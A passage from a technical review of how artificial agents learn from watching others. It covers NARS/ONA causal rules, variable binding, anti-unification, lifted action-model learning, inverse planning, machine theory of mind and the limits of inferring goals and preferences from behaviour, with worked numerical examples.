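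Recent projects have also made Narsese easier to write. *DriftScript* (2026) introduces a programming language for NARS agents, and *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) translates ordinary sentences into programs that ONA can run. Both help a person who can already describe what happened, but they don't help a robot work that out from a camera image.

### Short windows and the passing of time

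The window in Hammer's experiments held 20 events, and a longer one did not improve the scores in those games. Outside a game, 20 events may be too few, because the window covers less time when more is going on. A noisy crowd around the gate, for example, could push the press out of the window before the gate opened. Newer versions of ONA have replaced this window with a mechanism that can also use events the program has inferred.

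The program can handle a long task by chaining short rules, such as those that lead from the lever to the water, even if the whole sequence does not fit in the window. This does not work for a single cause with a long delay, because there are no intermediate steps to chain. For periods longer than the buffer, Wang suggests expressions such as "tomorrow", which the program would have to learn to use.

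Kristinn Thórisson, who works on AERA, a reasoning architecture that builds small causal models, considers the problem more serious. In a discussion begun by Ng (2024), in *[NAL-7] Can sequential conjunction and parallel conjunction be semantically unified*, he called "time ignorance" the Achilles' heel of NARS, arguing that an agent without a keen sense of time cannot represent cause and effect usefully. Hammer agreed that time matters and that earlier versions of NARS handled it badly. ONA stores an average delay with each rule and uses it to predict when the next event will come. But Hammer sees little need to make the passing of time a condition in a rule, since an agent can usually wait for some event instead. Waiting for an event works with a lamp that takes a moment to light up, but if a gate opens only when someone holds a lever down for three seconds, the sensory channel would have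 to report "held for three seconds" as an event.

### Too many rules

Once the window holds 20 events, each new event can form a rule with any of the 19 before it, and most of these rules will be useless. Wang and colleagues concede that treating succession as evidence of causation often leads to mistakes, but they reply that the program keeps collecting evidence for the competing rules and prefers the best supported one.

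Suppose the demonstrator scratches its ear one step before pressing the lever, and the gate opens one step after the press. With the time discount of 0.8, the rule about pressing has an expectation of 0.70 and the rule about scratching 0.67. In the next demonstration, the demonstrator presses the lever without scratching and the gate opens again, so the expectation for pressing rises to about 0.78. The rule about scratching stays at 0.67, because ONA counts a failure only when the demonstrator scratches and the gate doesn't open. Xu's program would also count a failure when the gate opens without scratching. This eliminates coincidences faster, but it also penalises the rule about pressing whenever the wind opens the gate.

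ONA keeps up to a fixed number of rules for each outcome and deletes those with the lowest expectation. Xu's program does much the same, typically keeping up to 100 links for each item. The program may therefore delete a correct new rule before it has gathered enough evidence, so Xu suggests protecting new links for a short period. When ONA runs out of room for concepts, it selects which to keep by how recently as well as how often it has used them, which gives new concepts a chance to remain.

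Even with unlimited memory, the program could not correct a mistake that the demonstrator's behaviour never exposes. If the demonstrator scratches its ear before every press and at no other time, each demonstration strengthens both the rule that pressing opens the gate and the rule that scratching does. After a hundred demonstrations, the program will be almost as confident in the scratching rule as in the pressing rule.

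## How does a rule about one agent become a rule that the observer can use?

The observer's rule about the lever still names the demonstrator, so the observer has no reason to act on it. Variable binding replaces the demonstrator with a variable that the observer can later fill with itself. This replacement is easy, but it is harder to decide which parts of a rule should vary and whether the observer can do what the demonstrator did.

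### The same form for "John" and "I"

Wang and colleagues write "John opened this door" and "I opened this door" as cases of one relation, *open*, with the agent in first place:

(John, door 1) → open

(SELF, door 1) → open

In NARS, SELF is a reserved term for the program as a whole. An operation is an event that the program can bring about by running a piece of code, and every operation has SELF as its agent. Replacing John with SELF in "John opens the door" therefore turns a description into a possible action, which the program could carry out by starting a motor.

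### Michael's car

Wang and colleagues demonstrate this in OpenNARS with the car example. The program receives two events and later a goal, and derives the rest:

| Statement | Where it comes from | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael sells a car | Input | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Michael gets rich | Input | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Whoever sells a car gets rich afterwards | Derived rule | 1.00 | 0.31 |
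| I am rich | Input goal | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| I sell a car | Derived goal | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The inputs have the default values. The rule's frequency is 1.00 because the program has a record of one sale, which supports the rule. Wang and colleagues give the rule's confidence but not the steps used to calculate it. Temporal induction probably gave a confidence of 0.45, which eternalization then lowered to 0.31.

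If this reconstruction is right, a rule about Michael alone would have the same confidence, 0.31, as the rule with a variable in his place, although the second rule is a claim about everyone and goes much further beyond the evidence.

To use the rule, the program matches its goal, "I am rich", with the rule's outcome, "X is rich". Replacing X with SELF makes them identical. The program makes the same substitution in the rule's condition, which turns "X sells a car" into "I sell a car". Finding values for variables that make two expressions identical is called unification.

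The derived goal's numbers are a desire-value, which measures how far an event is a goal for the program. Its confidence is the rule's confidence times the original goal's: 0.31 × 0.9 = 0.28. This step is also a reconstruction, but it fits a formula that Xu reports from earlier NARS practice, which multiplies the two frequencies together and the two confidences together. Xu now proposes also multiplying the new confidence by both frequencies, which changes nothing here because every frequency is 1. If only half of all sellers got rich, the old formula would leave the goal's confidence at 0.28, and the new one would halve it to 0.14.

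The car appears in only one event, and the rule keeps "car" as a fixed term. Michael appears in both events, so replacing him with the same variable each time preserves the link between selling and getting rich. With two different variables, the rule would mean that when one person sells a car, another person gets rich.

### Generalising no more than necessary

Logicians have studied this kind of generalisation since 1970, when Gordon Plotkin and John Reynolds independently introduced what is now called anti-unification (*Anti-unification and Generalization* (2023) surveys the work since then). It takes two expressions and finds one with variables that covers both. For example, the observer may have seen two agents at the gate:

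the demonstrator presses the lever → the gate opens

a visitor presses the lever → the gate opens

The procedure compares the two lines part by part, keeps what matches and puts a variable where they differ. The result is "X presses the lever → the gate opens". If the same difference occurs again, the procedure reuses the same variable. For example, if Michael sells something and then becomes rich, and Anna does the same, it produces a rule in which the seller and the rich person are the same X.

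Any two expressions have some generalisation, because a single variable covers both, as *Proof-Carrying Parameters in Certified Symbolic Execution* (2021) points out. But a rule consisting only of the variable "X" carries no information. Plotkin therefore looked for the least general generalisation, which covers both expressions and is at least as specific as any other expression that does. In his thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, he showed that any two clauses, the logical formulas he used for rules, have one.

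OpenNARS introduced the variable after one sale. Plotkin's method would have kept Michael's name until someone else sold a car, because the least general generalisation of a single example is the example itself. An observer that generalises as early as OpenNARS can use a rule after a single demonstration, but it will also form more bad rules, which it must discard as evidence comes in.

### Which terms should vary?

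For the gate, the observer could choose among several rules:

| Rule | Use to the observer |
|---|---|
| If the gate is closed and *the demonstrator* presses the lever, the gate opens | Too narrow: says nothing about the observer |
| If X is closed and Y presses Z, X opens | Too general: pressing a wall would open any closed box |
| If the gate is closed and Y presses the lever, the gate opens | Works for any agent at this gate |
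| If X is a closed gate, Z is the lever connected to X, and Y presses Z, X opens | Could also work at other gates |

The last rule has more variables than the one above it, but it is safer than the overly general rule because the condition "connected to" restricts which lever goes with which gate. The observer can form this rule only if its description of the scene includes that connection.

Anti-unification keeps every recorded detail that its examples share, whether or not the detail matters. If both agents wore a staff badge and the observer recorded it, the rule will include the badge until the observer sees someone without one open the gate. If the observer did not record the badges, the rule will cover everybody, even if the gate opens only for staff. A more careful procedure cannot correct that second error, because the relevant fact is missing from both examples.

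The gate example also differs from the car example because "I am rich" determines who should sell, while "the gate is open" does not mention an agent. When the observer works backwards from the open gate, it reaches "Y presses the lever" with Y still empty. A thirsty observer can fill Y with SELF and press the lever, or wait for the demonstrator to press it, since either opens the gate.

### Learning rules from records of behaviour

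Researchers in automated planning have worked on the same problem with much longer observations. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, so it needs to know each action's preconditions and effects. STRIPS is a standard language for describing them. A description is "lifted" if it uses variables instead of particular objects, so that one description of picking up a parcel covers every parcel.

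Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, introduced an algorithm called SIFT that learns such descriptions from lists of actions, without seeing the situations in which they happened. One of their examples amounts to this record:

pick up the parcel in cell A; move from A to B; drop the parcel in B; pick up the parcel in B

SIFT tests hypotheses about which hidden properties could explain such an order. One hypothesis is that the parcel has a property that only picking up and dropping can change. SIFT keeps this hypothesis because the two actions alternate in the record, so one could switch the property on and the other off. A person would call the property "being held". Another hypothesis is that only picking up changes the property. SIFT rejects this one because the second pick-up would have to switch on something that was already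 on, and SIFT assumes that the effects of an action always change something.

SIFT was tested on 14 planning problems, with five records of random actions for each. For 12 of the problems, it learned rules from records of 25 to 800 actions, and those rules correctly separated possible from impossible action sequences in every test on larger versions of the problem. It failed almost completely on the other two, even with records of 10,000 actions. One of these was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes and can get them permanently stuck, so random play soon stopped producing anything informative. When the researchers added an action for pulling boxes, SIFT learned the rules. An observer could have the same trouble learning from a demonstrator that never undoes its actions.

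SIFT received no rewards and no information about what the actions were meant to achieve. But it needs accurate records, because a single wrong entry can make it reject a correct property, whereas a NARS program would only lower a frequency in response. Gösgens and colleagues suggest rejecting a property only after several records contradict it, but had not tested this.

SIFT also needs more detail than a natural description contains. To record a move in a sliding-tile puzzle, someone has to name the tile, the place it left and the place it reached. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) made up for missing details by giving the program the full situation at each step. In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) did without the situation in most of their test problems. Their records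 named on average 55% of the objects and places that the original descriptions required, and the learned rules passed every test.

In one example, several agents deliver parcels. The record shows which agent picks up a parcel, but when an agent drops one, it shows only which parcel was dropped. The program learns that a parcel has one holder at a time, and so works out who dropped it and where. The agent and the parcel are both variables in these rules, so a rule learned from one agent's deliveries also applies to the others.

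All these programs receive the names of the actions, but an observer usually sees only how the scene changes. The program in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) gets images of the intermediate situations and has to work out both the actions and their rules. Neural networks guess the situation in each image and the action between one image and the next. Periodically, a separate solver takes three or four sequences and finds the smallest changes that make the guesses logically consistent. The networks then train on the corrected guesses.

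The program recovered the true rules in all six test settings, although it misidentified some individual actions (in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle it got 81% right). However, the researchers gave it considerable help: symbolic descriptions of the first and last situation in each sequence, a list of the objects, the vocabulary for describing situations, and the name of each action with the kinds of object it involves. The program had to find each action's preconditions and effects, but it did not have to decide what counts as an action.

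### An observer with a different body

A rule whose variable can stand for any agent may still describe an action that some agents can't perform. For example, a chimpanzee may be able to press a stiff lever that a bee can't. In NARS, the concept of SELF initially consists of the operations built into the program, or as Wang and colleagues put it, "I am whatever I can do and feel". A program without an operation for pressing can still derive the goal "I press the lever", but it has no code to carry out that action.

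It may have a different way to get the lever down. Suppose the observer notices that the lever moves before the gate opens. It can then split its rule in two:

X presses the lever → the lever goes down

the lever goes down → the gate opens

Only the upper rule depends on the agent's body. The lower rule includes no agent, so the observer can use it by moving the lever however it can, such as by leaning on it or dropping a stone on it. The bumblebees that moved a ball by an easier method than the demonstrator's would fit this description. However, the observer can split the original rule into these two only if it perceives the lever's movement as a separate event.

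According to Temple University's *Goal and Operation*, a NARS program can also extend its body by registering new operations that run on outside devices, so a robot without a hand could acquire a gripper. The program would then have to learn when the gripper works and what it does.

Even an observer with suitable limbs has to recognise that the demonstrator's movement and its own are the same action. In the car example, the people who typed in the events used the program's own word for selling, so the program didn't have to make this match. A robot watching a person may see fingers close around a handle, while its own command drives a suction cup forward. NARS treats these as two unrelated terms until something connects them. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem, and replacing the agent with a variable does not solve it.

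The planning programs also don't learn what a newcomer can do. SIFT treats permanent facts that limit who can do what to which object separately from facts that actions change. It notes which combinations occurred in its records, but somebody has to state the permanent facts for a new situation. If an observer has never appeared in a record, no entry shows that it can press a lever.

### Relations that nobody trained

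The observer may also face a different device. If it has learned that a pedal at another gate does the same job as the lever, it must transfer the lever's role to the pedal to use what it saw. People readily make such transfers with symbols. Someone who learns that A is the same as B and B is the same as C will usually treat C as the same as A. If A then turns out to be dangerous, they may avoid C without having had a bad experience with it.

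*Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system* (2025) shows how NARS could do this. It works through two tasks based on experiments with people, one about sameness and one about opposites, and derives relations that the training did not include. According to the psychological theory behind the paper, a learner needs many examples of a pattern, such as "if X is the same as Y, then Y is the same as X", before extending it to new pairs. The variables here stand for symbols or objects rather than agents, but they serve the same purpose as in the car example.

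These conclusions were derived on paper, not by running a program. The derivations show that the logic permits the conclusions, but not that a program with limited time and memory would reach them when it could draw many others. In *Machine Psychology*, Johansson (2024) ran ONA on three simpler tasks, and it reached 100% correct choices in the easiest. In these tasks, ONA chose between stimuli and received feedback on its own choices, so the results don't show that it can transfer a relation it has only observed.

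### From a goal to an action

The published car example stops once the program has derived the goal, so it doesn't sell anything. To act on a goal, the program must also check that the current situation meets the rule's conditions.

Xu's rules show how this would work at the gate. After one demonstration, the observer has the rule "the gate is closed, then I press the lever, then the gate opens" with confidence 0.45 (leaving out eternalization). Its goal that the gate be open has confidence 0.9. Working backwards, it derives a goal for the whole sequence with confidence 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.41. It sees, again with confidence 0.9, that the gate is already closed, so it derives the remaining goal of pressing the lever with confidence 0.36. After five demonstrations, the rule's confidence is 0.80, and the same calculation gives 0.65. Each demonstration therefore strengthens the observer's inclination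 to press the lever without increasing its desire for the water.

The program may have several reasons for or against pressing. It combines them by revision, just as it combines evidence for a belief, and a decision rule then determines whether to act. According to Wang and colleagues, the program requires less confidence to act in situations it evaluates as highly emotional, where there may be no time to collect more evidence.

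If no action has enough support, the program does nothing. Xu contrasts this with a standard reinforcement learner, which takes the available action with the highest expected return, even if all the expected returns are negative. Such a learner can choose to do nothing only if its designer has included that as one of the available actions.

### Avoiding what hurt someone else

Suppose the observer sees the demonstrator press a button while a warning light is on and get a shock. Replacing the demonstrator with a variable gives the rule that anyone who presses the button while the light is on gets hurt. The observer should conclude that it should not press the button while the light is on. But a goal in NARS is something to bring about, and earlier NARS work usually expressed avoidance as the goal "I am not hurt".

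Xu shows how this goes wrong with a program that believes that pressing a button under the light leads to hurt, with frequency 0.7, and that pressing it in general is followed by no hurt, with frequency 0.9. The program's goal is "not hurt", so it finds the rule with this outcome, the one about pressing in general, and derives the goal of pressing the button. Pressing is pointless when the light is off, because doing nothing would be just as safe. The program may still press when the light is on, because the rule in favour of pressing has the higher frequency.

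According to Xu, the notation doesn't distinguish wanting an absence of hurt, which gives the program a reason to do things that produce this absence, from wanting to avoid hurt, which only gives it a reason not to do things that cause hurt. Xu therefore adds anti-goals, which are events to avoid. If an action leads to an anti-goal, the action becomes an anti-goal too, and the program suppresses it. The belief that pressing is usually harmless then gives the program no reason to press.

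Sometimes an agent has to act to stay safe, for instance when the light signals a coming shock and the button cancels it. Xu handles this with an operation called "prevent", which turns avoiding an event into the goal of preventing it. To learn that pressing prevents the shock, the program needs evidence that the shock fails to come when someone presses and does come when nobody does. A demonstrator that presses the button every time provides no evidence of what happens when nobody presses it.

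In Xu's tests, a small program pressed a button at random for 80 cycles and then chose for itself for another 80. It learned to press or hold back correctly in four settings, two with food and two with hurt. But it learned from its own presses, so the tests did not include harm to another agent.

A program by Wang and colleagues has built-in rules that anything that hurts SELF frightens it, and that it should run from whatever frightens it. After a wolf has hurt it, it runs from wolves. These rules do not apply when a wolf bites somebody else. For the program to learn this fear by watching, the rules would need a variable for the victim, as they already have for the attacker. Even then, the observer would have to be vulnerable to the same things as the victim. A fence that gives a barefoot person a shock, for example, may do nothing to a robot on rubber wheels.

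## How can an observer work out what another agent is trying to do?

An observer can work out a demonstrator's goal by asking which goal would make its actions sensible. The rule about the lever does not include the demonstrator's reason for pressing it, but if the demonstrator then turns left towards the food instead of right towards the water, it probably wants the food. Researchers call this inverse planning because it reverses planning, which starts from a goal and finds actions to reach it. The observer has to assume something about how well the demonstrator plans, and the main objection to the method concerns that assumption.

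### Running a planner backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the idea into a calculation. Every step costs the demonstrator something until it reaches its goal. The cost-to-go of an action is the cost of taking it and then following the cheapest route to the goal. The observer assumes that the demonstrator tends to take cheaper actions but sometimes doesn't:

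probability of an action, given a goal ∝ exp(−β × cost-to-go)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities of all the available actions must add up to 1. The number β describes how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and at a high β it almost always takes the cheapest action. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

probability of a goal, given the actions ∝ prior probability of the goal × product of the action probabilities under that goal

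The prior is how likely the goal seemed before the demonstrator moved.

Suppose the demonstrator stands in a corridor with food some way to the left and water some way to the right. The observer considers both goals equally likely and sets β to 1. If the demonstrator wants the food, a step left shortens its remaining route by one step and a step right lengthens it by one, so the routes left after the two moves differ by two steps. It therefore steps left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If it wants the water, it steps left with probability 0.12.

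When the demonstrator steps left, the food becomes the nearer goal, and the probability that the demonstrator wants it rises from 0.50 to 0.88. A second step left raises this probability to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98. If β were 0.5, the first step would have raised it only to 0.73, because the observer would expect the demonstrator to wander more.

The observer can also predict the next move by averaging over the goals. After the first step, the probability of another step left is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79. A predictive rule about this corridor would need at least one earlier sighting of somebody walking down it. Inverse planning instead needs a map, a list of possible goals and a value for β.

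### Goals that change on the way

Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model with people's judgements. Sixteen people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the dot could go around a wall or through a gap in it. When it went around, people doubted that it was heading for goal B, because the gap would have been a shorter way there. If it then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds.

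A model in which the goal stays fixed is slow to make that change. The version that fitted best allows a small probability that the demonstrator picks a new goal after any move. The corridor shows the difference. Let the demonstrator take two steps left and then one step right, and let the probability of picking a new goal at random be 0.25. The probability that it wants the food develops like this:

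| What the observer assumes | After left | After left, left | After left, left, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal never changes | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| The goal may change | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Only the last move counts | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The model with changing goals had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, compared with 0.82 for the model with a fixed goal. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model.

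The crude rule in the bottom row scored 0.96 and 0.91, almost as high as the best model. On most paths the last move and the whole path point to the same goal, so these paths can't show whether people do anything more elaborate. Better evidence comes from a few paths whose latest moves fitted A and B equally well. If the dot had earlier gone around the wall, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, which the crude rule could not predict. The researchers had told everyone that the dots were intelligent aliens heading for marked goals, so nobody had to recognise an agent or come up with its possible goals.

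### Comparing the costs of two plans

Inverse planning in this form needs the cost-to-go of every action the demonstrator could have taken along its path. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to use an ordinary planning program instead. For each possible goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If avoiding the observed actions would make a goal much more expensive to reach, those actions are good evidence for that goal:

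P(actions | goal) / P(no such actions | goal) = exp(−β × (cost with them − cost without them))

For example, a demonstrator that cannot move diagonally begins by going up. One possible goal lies straight above it, and two others lie above it to the left and to the right. Going up first adds no steps to the shortest route to any of the three. Avoiding that step would add two steps to the route to the goal straight above but none to the routes to the others, since the demonstrator could begin by going sideways instead. With equal priors and β = 1, the goal straight above gets a probability of 0.47 and the others get 0.27 each.

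The observer doesn't need to see every action. In one test, a program had to identify which of 20 words an agent was spelling with six lettered blocks. When it was given a tenth of the actions, the true word was always among those it rated most likely, but about six words tied for first place on average. When it was given half of them, about two words tied. The program took about 20 minutes or more per problem with a planner that always finds an optimal plan. With a faster planner that stopped at its first plan, it took under a minute, but it put the true word first in only 54% of the problems, even when given half the actions.

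The method compares only the best plan that contains the observed action with the best plan that doesn't, so its probabilities can be wrong. If four plans are equally good and one of them contains the action, the action should have a probability of one in four, but the formula gives one in two. Ramírez and Geffner also assume that actions always have their intended effects, and that both demonstrator and observer know the exact starting state.

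### The observer as its own model

Variable binding lets the observer substitute itself for the demonstrator in a rule. The observer could also make the reverse substitution, and ask what it would be trying to achieve if it were moving like the demonstrator. Simulation theory, in philosophy and psychology, is the idea that people understand each other in this way. Its supporters cite mirror neurons, which are active both when an individual performs an action and when it sees another perform it.

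This kind of observer doesn't need a separate theory of other agents, because it reuses the mechanism that chooses its own actions. But it has to replace its own desires and abilities with the demonstrator's. Otherwise, a thirsty observer will expect other agents to head for water even when they aren't thirsty.

Before an observer can look for an agent's goal, it must work out which parts of a scene are agents. If an apple rolls off a table and a cat jumps off it, the observer should look for a goal only behind the cat's movement. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) suggest using simulation to make this distinction. The observer would treat something as an agent if a variation of the observer's own way of choosing actions can predict what that thing does.

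The test used a grid of 15 × 15 squares. One agent learned to collect food by reinforcement learning, and a second learned to reach the lower-left edge in the same way. The observer began with a copy of the food collector's neural networks and watched the second agent alongside a decoy that moved at random. It received no rewards while watching and was not told which of the two was the agent or what actions the agent was taking. The observer adjusted its networks until they predicted the next scene as the result of an agent's choice. Penalties kept the networks close to the food collector's and stopped the observer from spreading its predictions over many actions.

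Kuhn and colleagues then let the observer play the edge game itself. Over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and nearly as well as the agent it had watched. They conclude that the observer must have detected which mover was the agent, since it could have learned nothing useful from the decoy's movements.

This is a small first result. The observer was a food collector with the same design as the agent it had to find, and the researchers did not test a scene with two real agents. They also report no comparison with an observer that started from scratch, so it is unclear how much the experience of collecting food helped. The random wanderer was probably an easy decoy, because a ball rolling steadily into a corner would look much more like something with a goal.

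### A network trained on many agents

A program can learn from examples what agents are like, instead of assuming that they plan or that they resemble the observer. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration. Its network observed many simulated agents in small grid worlds and learned to predict what each would do next. One part summarised an agent's past episodes, another summarised the current episode so far, and a third used both summaries to make the prediction.

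In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five actions with its own fixed probabilities. In one population nearly every agent favoured a single action, while in another most agents spread their choices widely. Suppose the network sees a new agent move left once. The correct probability that the agent's next move is also left is 0.96 if it comes from the first population and 0.25 if it comes from the second. After training on 1,000 agents from one population, the network came close to the correct values for that population without being given the formula for calculating them.

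The network did worse when the researchers trained it on one population of agents and tested it on another. A network trained on agents with a favourite action infers too much from a single move by an agent without one. Inverse planning fails in a similar way when β is wrong, but a researcher can see and change β, whereas the network's assumptions are spread over its weights.

In later experiments, the network learned to infer the goals of agents that planned, and to predict the behaviour of agents with false beliefs about where things were. Once trained, it made predictions quickly because it didn't have to work out a plan for every possible goal.

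### Inferring rewards instead of predicting actions

Inverse reinforcement learning extends inverse planning from a single goal to a whole reward function, which assigns a number to everything that could happen. The observer receives no rewards itself. It looks for rewards that would make the demonstrator's behaviour the best or nearly the best available, and attributes them to the demonstrator. Learning only which action the demonstrator takes in each situation is often enough to predict it in a familiar place, but this can fail when something changes. Suppose the demonstrator goes left for food, and someone then swaps the food with the water on the right. An observer that has learned only "it goes left" will predict left, while one that has inferred a reward for food will predict right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational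 agents*, note that a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than a list of what to do in each situation. Knowing the reward function also allows the observer to do better than the demonstrator, since it can plan a better route to the same end.

### Expecting the same intention elsewhere

After two steps left in the corridor, the observer is 98% sure that the demonstrator wants food. If it meets the same demonstrator the next day in a corridor with the food on the right, it can use that 98% as its prior and expect a step to the right with probability 0.87. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used inferred goals in this way to predict how an agent would act in new situations or when the constraints on it changed. Infants under a year old seem to have a similar expectation about moving shapes on a screen.

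Neither formula determines whether yesterday's setting is similar enough to today's, so the observer has to judge how much of the 0.98 to carry over. If the observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the demonstrator has chosen afresh between food and water, the prior drops to 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.84. Similarity depends mainly on whether the demonstrator has the same options and is in the same condition, for example equally hungry, and the corridors' appearance matters little.

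The programs judge similarity in different ways. In NARS, two settings are alike if the observer finds that both meet a rule's conditions. The network of Rabinowitz and colleagues learns in training to separate the traits an agent keeps across episodes from what holds only in the current one. Either method can miss something that matters. If hunger is not among the rule's conditions, or never varied in training, the observer will expect a demonstrator that has just eaten to go for the food again.

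The expectation can also fail because the demonstrator doesn't know what the observer knows. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hungry friend who doesn't know where to find a good restaurant. Following this friend would be a mistake even for someone who wants the same meal. The paper's model therefore uses the same two formulas to score each combination of a goal and a belief by how well it explains the demonstrator's actions.

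This makes the observer more cautious. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the demonstrator in the corridor has mixed up where the food and water are. One step left then raises the probability that the demonstrator wants food to 0.73 instead of 0.88. Further steps left can never raise it above 0.80, because a confused demonstrator looking for water would also keep walking left. The observer can be sure only when the demonstrator arrives and either eats or turns round.

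### Letting a language model set up the problem

A researcher can list the possible goals and beliefs by hand for a corridor, but this is much harder for an everyday story. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model instead. The model generates a few candidate goals or beliefs from the story and estimates the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program adds another mental variable or includes an earlier event, as long as the gain in certainty justifies the extra complexity.

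In one story, a florist called Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses. A monkey then damages them, and Kavya begins to make a bouquet with them. The program has to infer what she believes about the roses. At first it considered only their state, what Kavya had observed and what she believed, and it gave a probability of 0.50 that she thought they were fresh. It then added her goal and her action. Her action suggests that she thinks the roses are fresh, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged.

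On five sets of such questions, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly on average. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model it runs on, got 63.4% when it answered directly, so most of the gain must come from the inverse planning. The gain varied a lot between sets. On one with long descriptions, AutoToM scored 75.5% and GPT-4o 44.0%, but on another with short stories they scored 86.9% and 82.4%. Models that researchers specified by hand for each set reached 82.7%, which suggests that the automatic set-up loses little accuracy.

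The questions concern beliefs as well as goals, so these averages do not measure goal inference alone. They are also weak evidence about current language models, because the models compared date from early 2025 or before and much stronger ones have appeared since. In the final version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM also outperformed large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AutoToM still sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, and the language model it uses can misjudge the probabilities when several hypotheses are similar.

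### Can behaviour reveal both goals and rationality?

Every method so far assumes something about how the demonstrator chooses its actions, such as that it follows the exponential formula or resembles the agents in the training set. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot get this knowledge from behaviour. Their argument runs as follows:

1. What an agent does depends on what it wants and on how it turns its wants into actions, and an observer sees only the result.
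2. For any set of wants, some way of choosing actions would produce exactly the behaviour that the observer has seen.
3. So behaviour alone does not rule out any set of wants.
4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler.
5. An observer must therefore assume something about the agent's wants or its rationality that it cannot learn by watching.

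The second premise may sound surprising, but it is easy to prove, since one possible way of choosing is to ignore one's wants altogether. Consider the demonstrator that presses the lever, walks through the gate and eats. All these explanations fit:

| What it wants | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| Food | It plans well |
| To avoid food | It always does what serves its wants worst |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed routine |
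| To make precisely these movements | It does whatever it wants most at that moment |

The positive value of β is the only reason Baker's formula excludes the explanation that the demonstrator wants to avoid food. If β were −1, the demonstrator would prefer less efficient actions, and the same step left in the corridor would give a probability of 0.88 that it wants the water.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because scientists normally rule out absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses the explanation. Any full account of what an agent wants and how it chooses is enough to generate the agent's behaviour, so a program that only describes the behaviour ("it follows this routine") can't be much longer than the sensible account. Reversing both the wants and the way of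 choosing also takes few extra symbols. The lengths depend on the programming language, so the argument is not a strict proof, but only a rather contrived language would avoid the problem.

### Varied settings and known limits

Watching the demonstrator in varied settings resolves some ambiguities. At the gate, it may have wanted the food or just to get to the other side, and the observer can find out by seeing what it does when the food lies outside. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, enough different settings can in principle reveal its rewards except for their scale, because doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Varied settings also count against the fixed routine in practice, because the observer can't use a routine pieced together from past movements to predict what the demonstrator will do at a new gate, but can make a prediction by assuming it wants food.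 Varied settings can't rule out the reversed explanation, though, because an agent that wants to avoid food and always chooses badly also goes for the food in every setting.

Knowing the agent's limits helps more. An observer that knows the agent is short-sighted, for example, won't take its failure to store food as a sign that it dislikes eating later. Even mistakes can be informative if the observer knows what kind to expect. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), if all the observer knows is that a learner's losses from wrong choices become negligible in the long run, it can work out only which action the learner prefers in each situation. If the learner follows the exponential formula, it also takes its second choice more often than its third, which reveals how it ranks them. The observer's error then depends on how often it has seen the learner in each situation.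 People don't quite fit the formula, since following it exactly would require perfect estimates of what each action is worth.

Sometimes an observer can't learn enough about an agent's goals even when it knows the agent's limitations. Many people, for example, discount the future hyperbolically, so a day's delay matters much more to them if it starts today than if it starts a month from now. They may plan to save next month's pay and then spend it when it arrives. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't infer enough about such an agent's rewards to work out the best course of action for it.

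People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and they often agree about who is acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they make mistakes, and they propose building such assumptions into programs. This seems the right response to their argument, and the methods described above already do it crudely when they assume a positive β or a short list of plausible goals.

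An observer can also act sensibly without knowing exactly what the other agent wants. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the option with the best worst-case result across all the rewards that fit the evidence. For example, an observer that can't tell whether the demonstrator wants the food or the space behind the gate can help by opening the gate, which serves both goals.

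An observer that only needs to predict behaviour often doesn't need to know which explanation is right. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares two sets of wants that predict the same behaviour in every situation to two physical theories with identical predictions. Either set works for forecasting. The observer could even predict whether the demonstrator will press the lever tomorrow by assuming that the demonstrator hates food and chooses badly. But that assumption would mislead an observer trying to give the demonstrator what it wants.

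## What can be learned from an agent with different goals?

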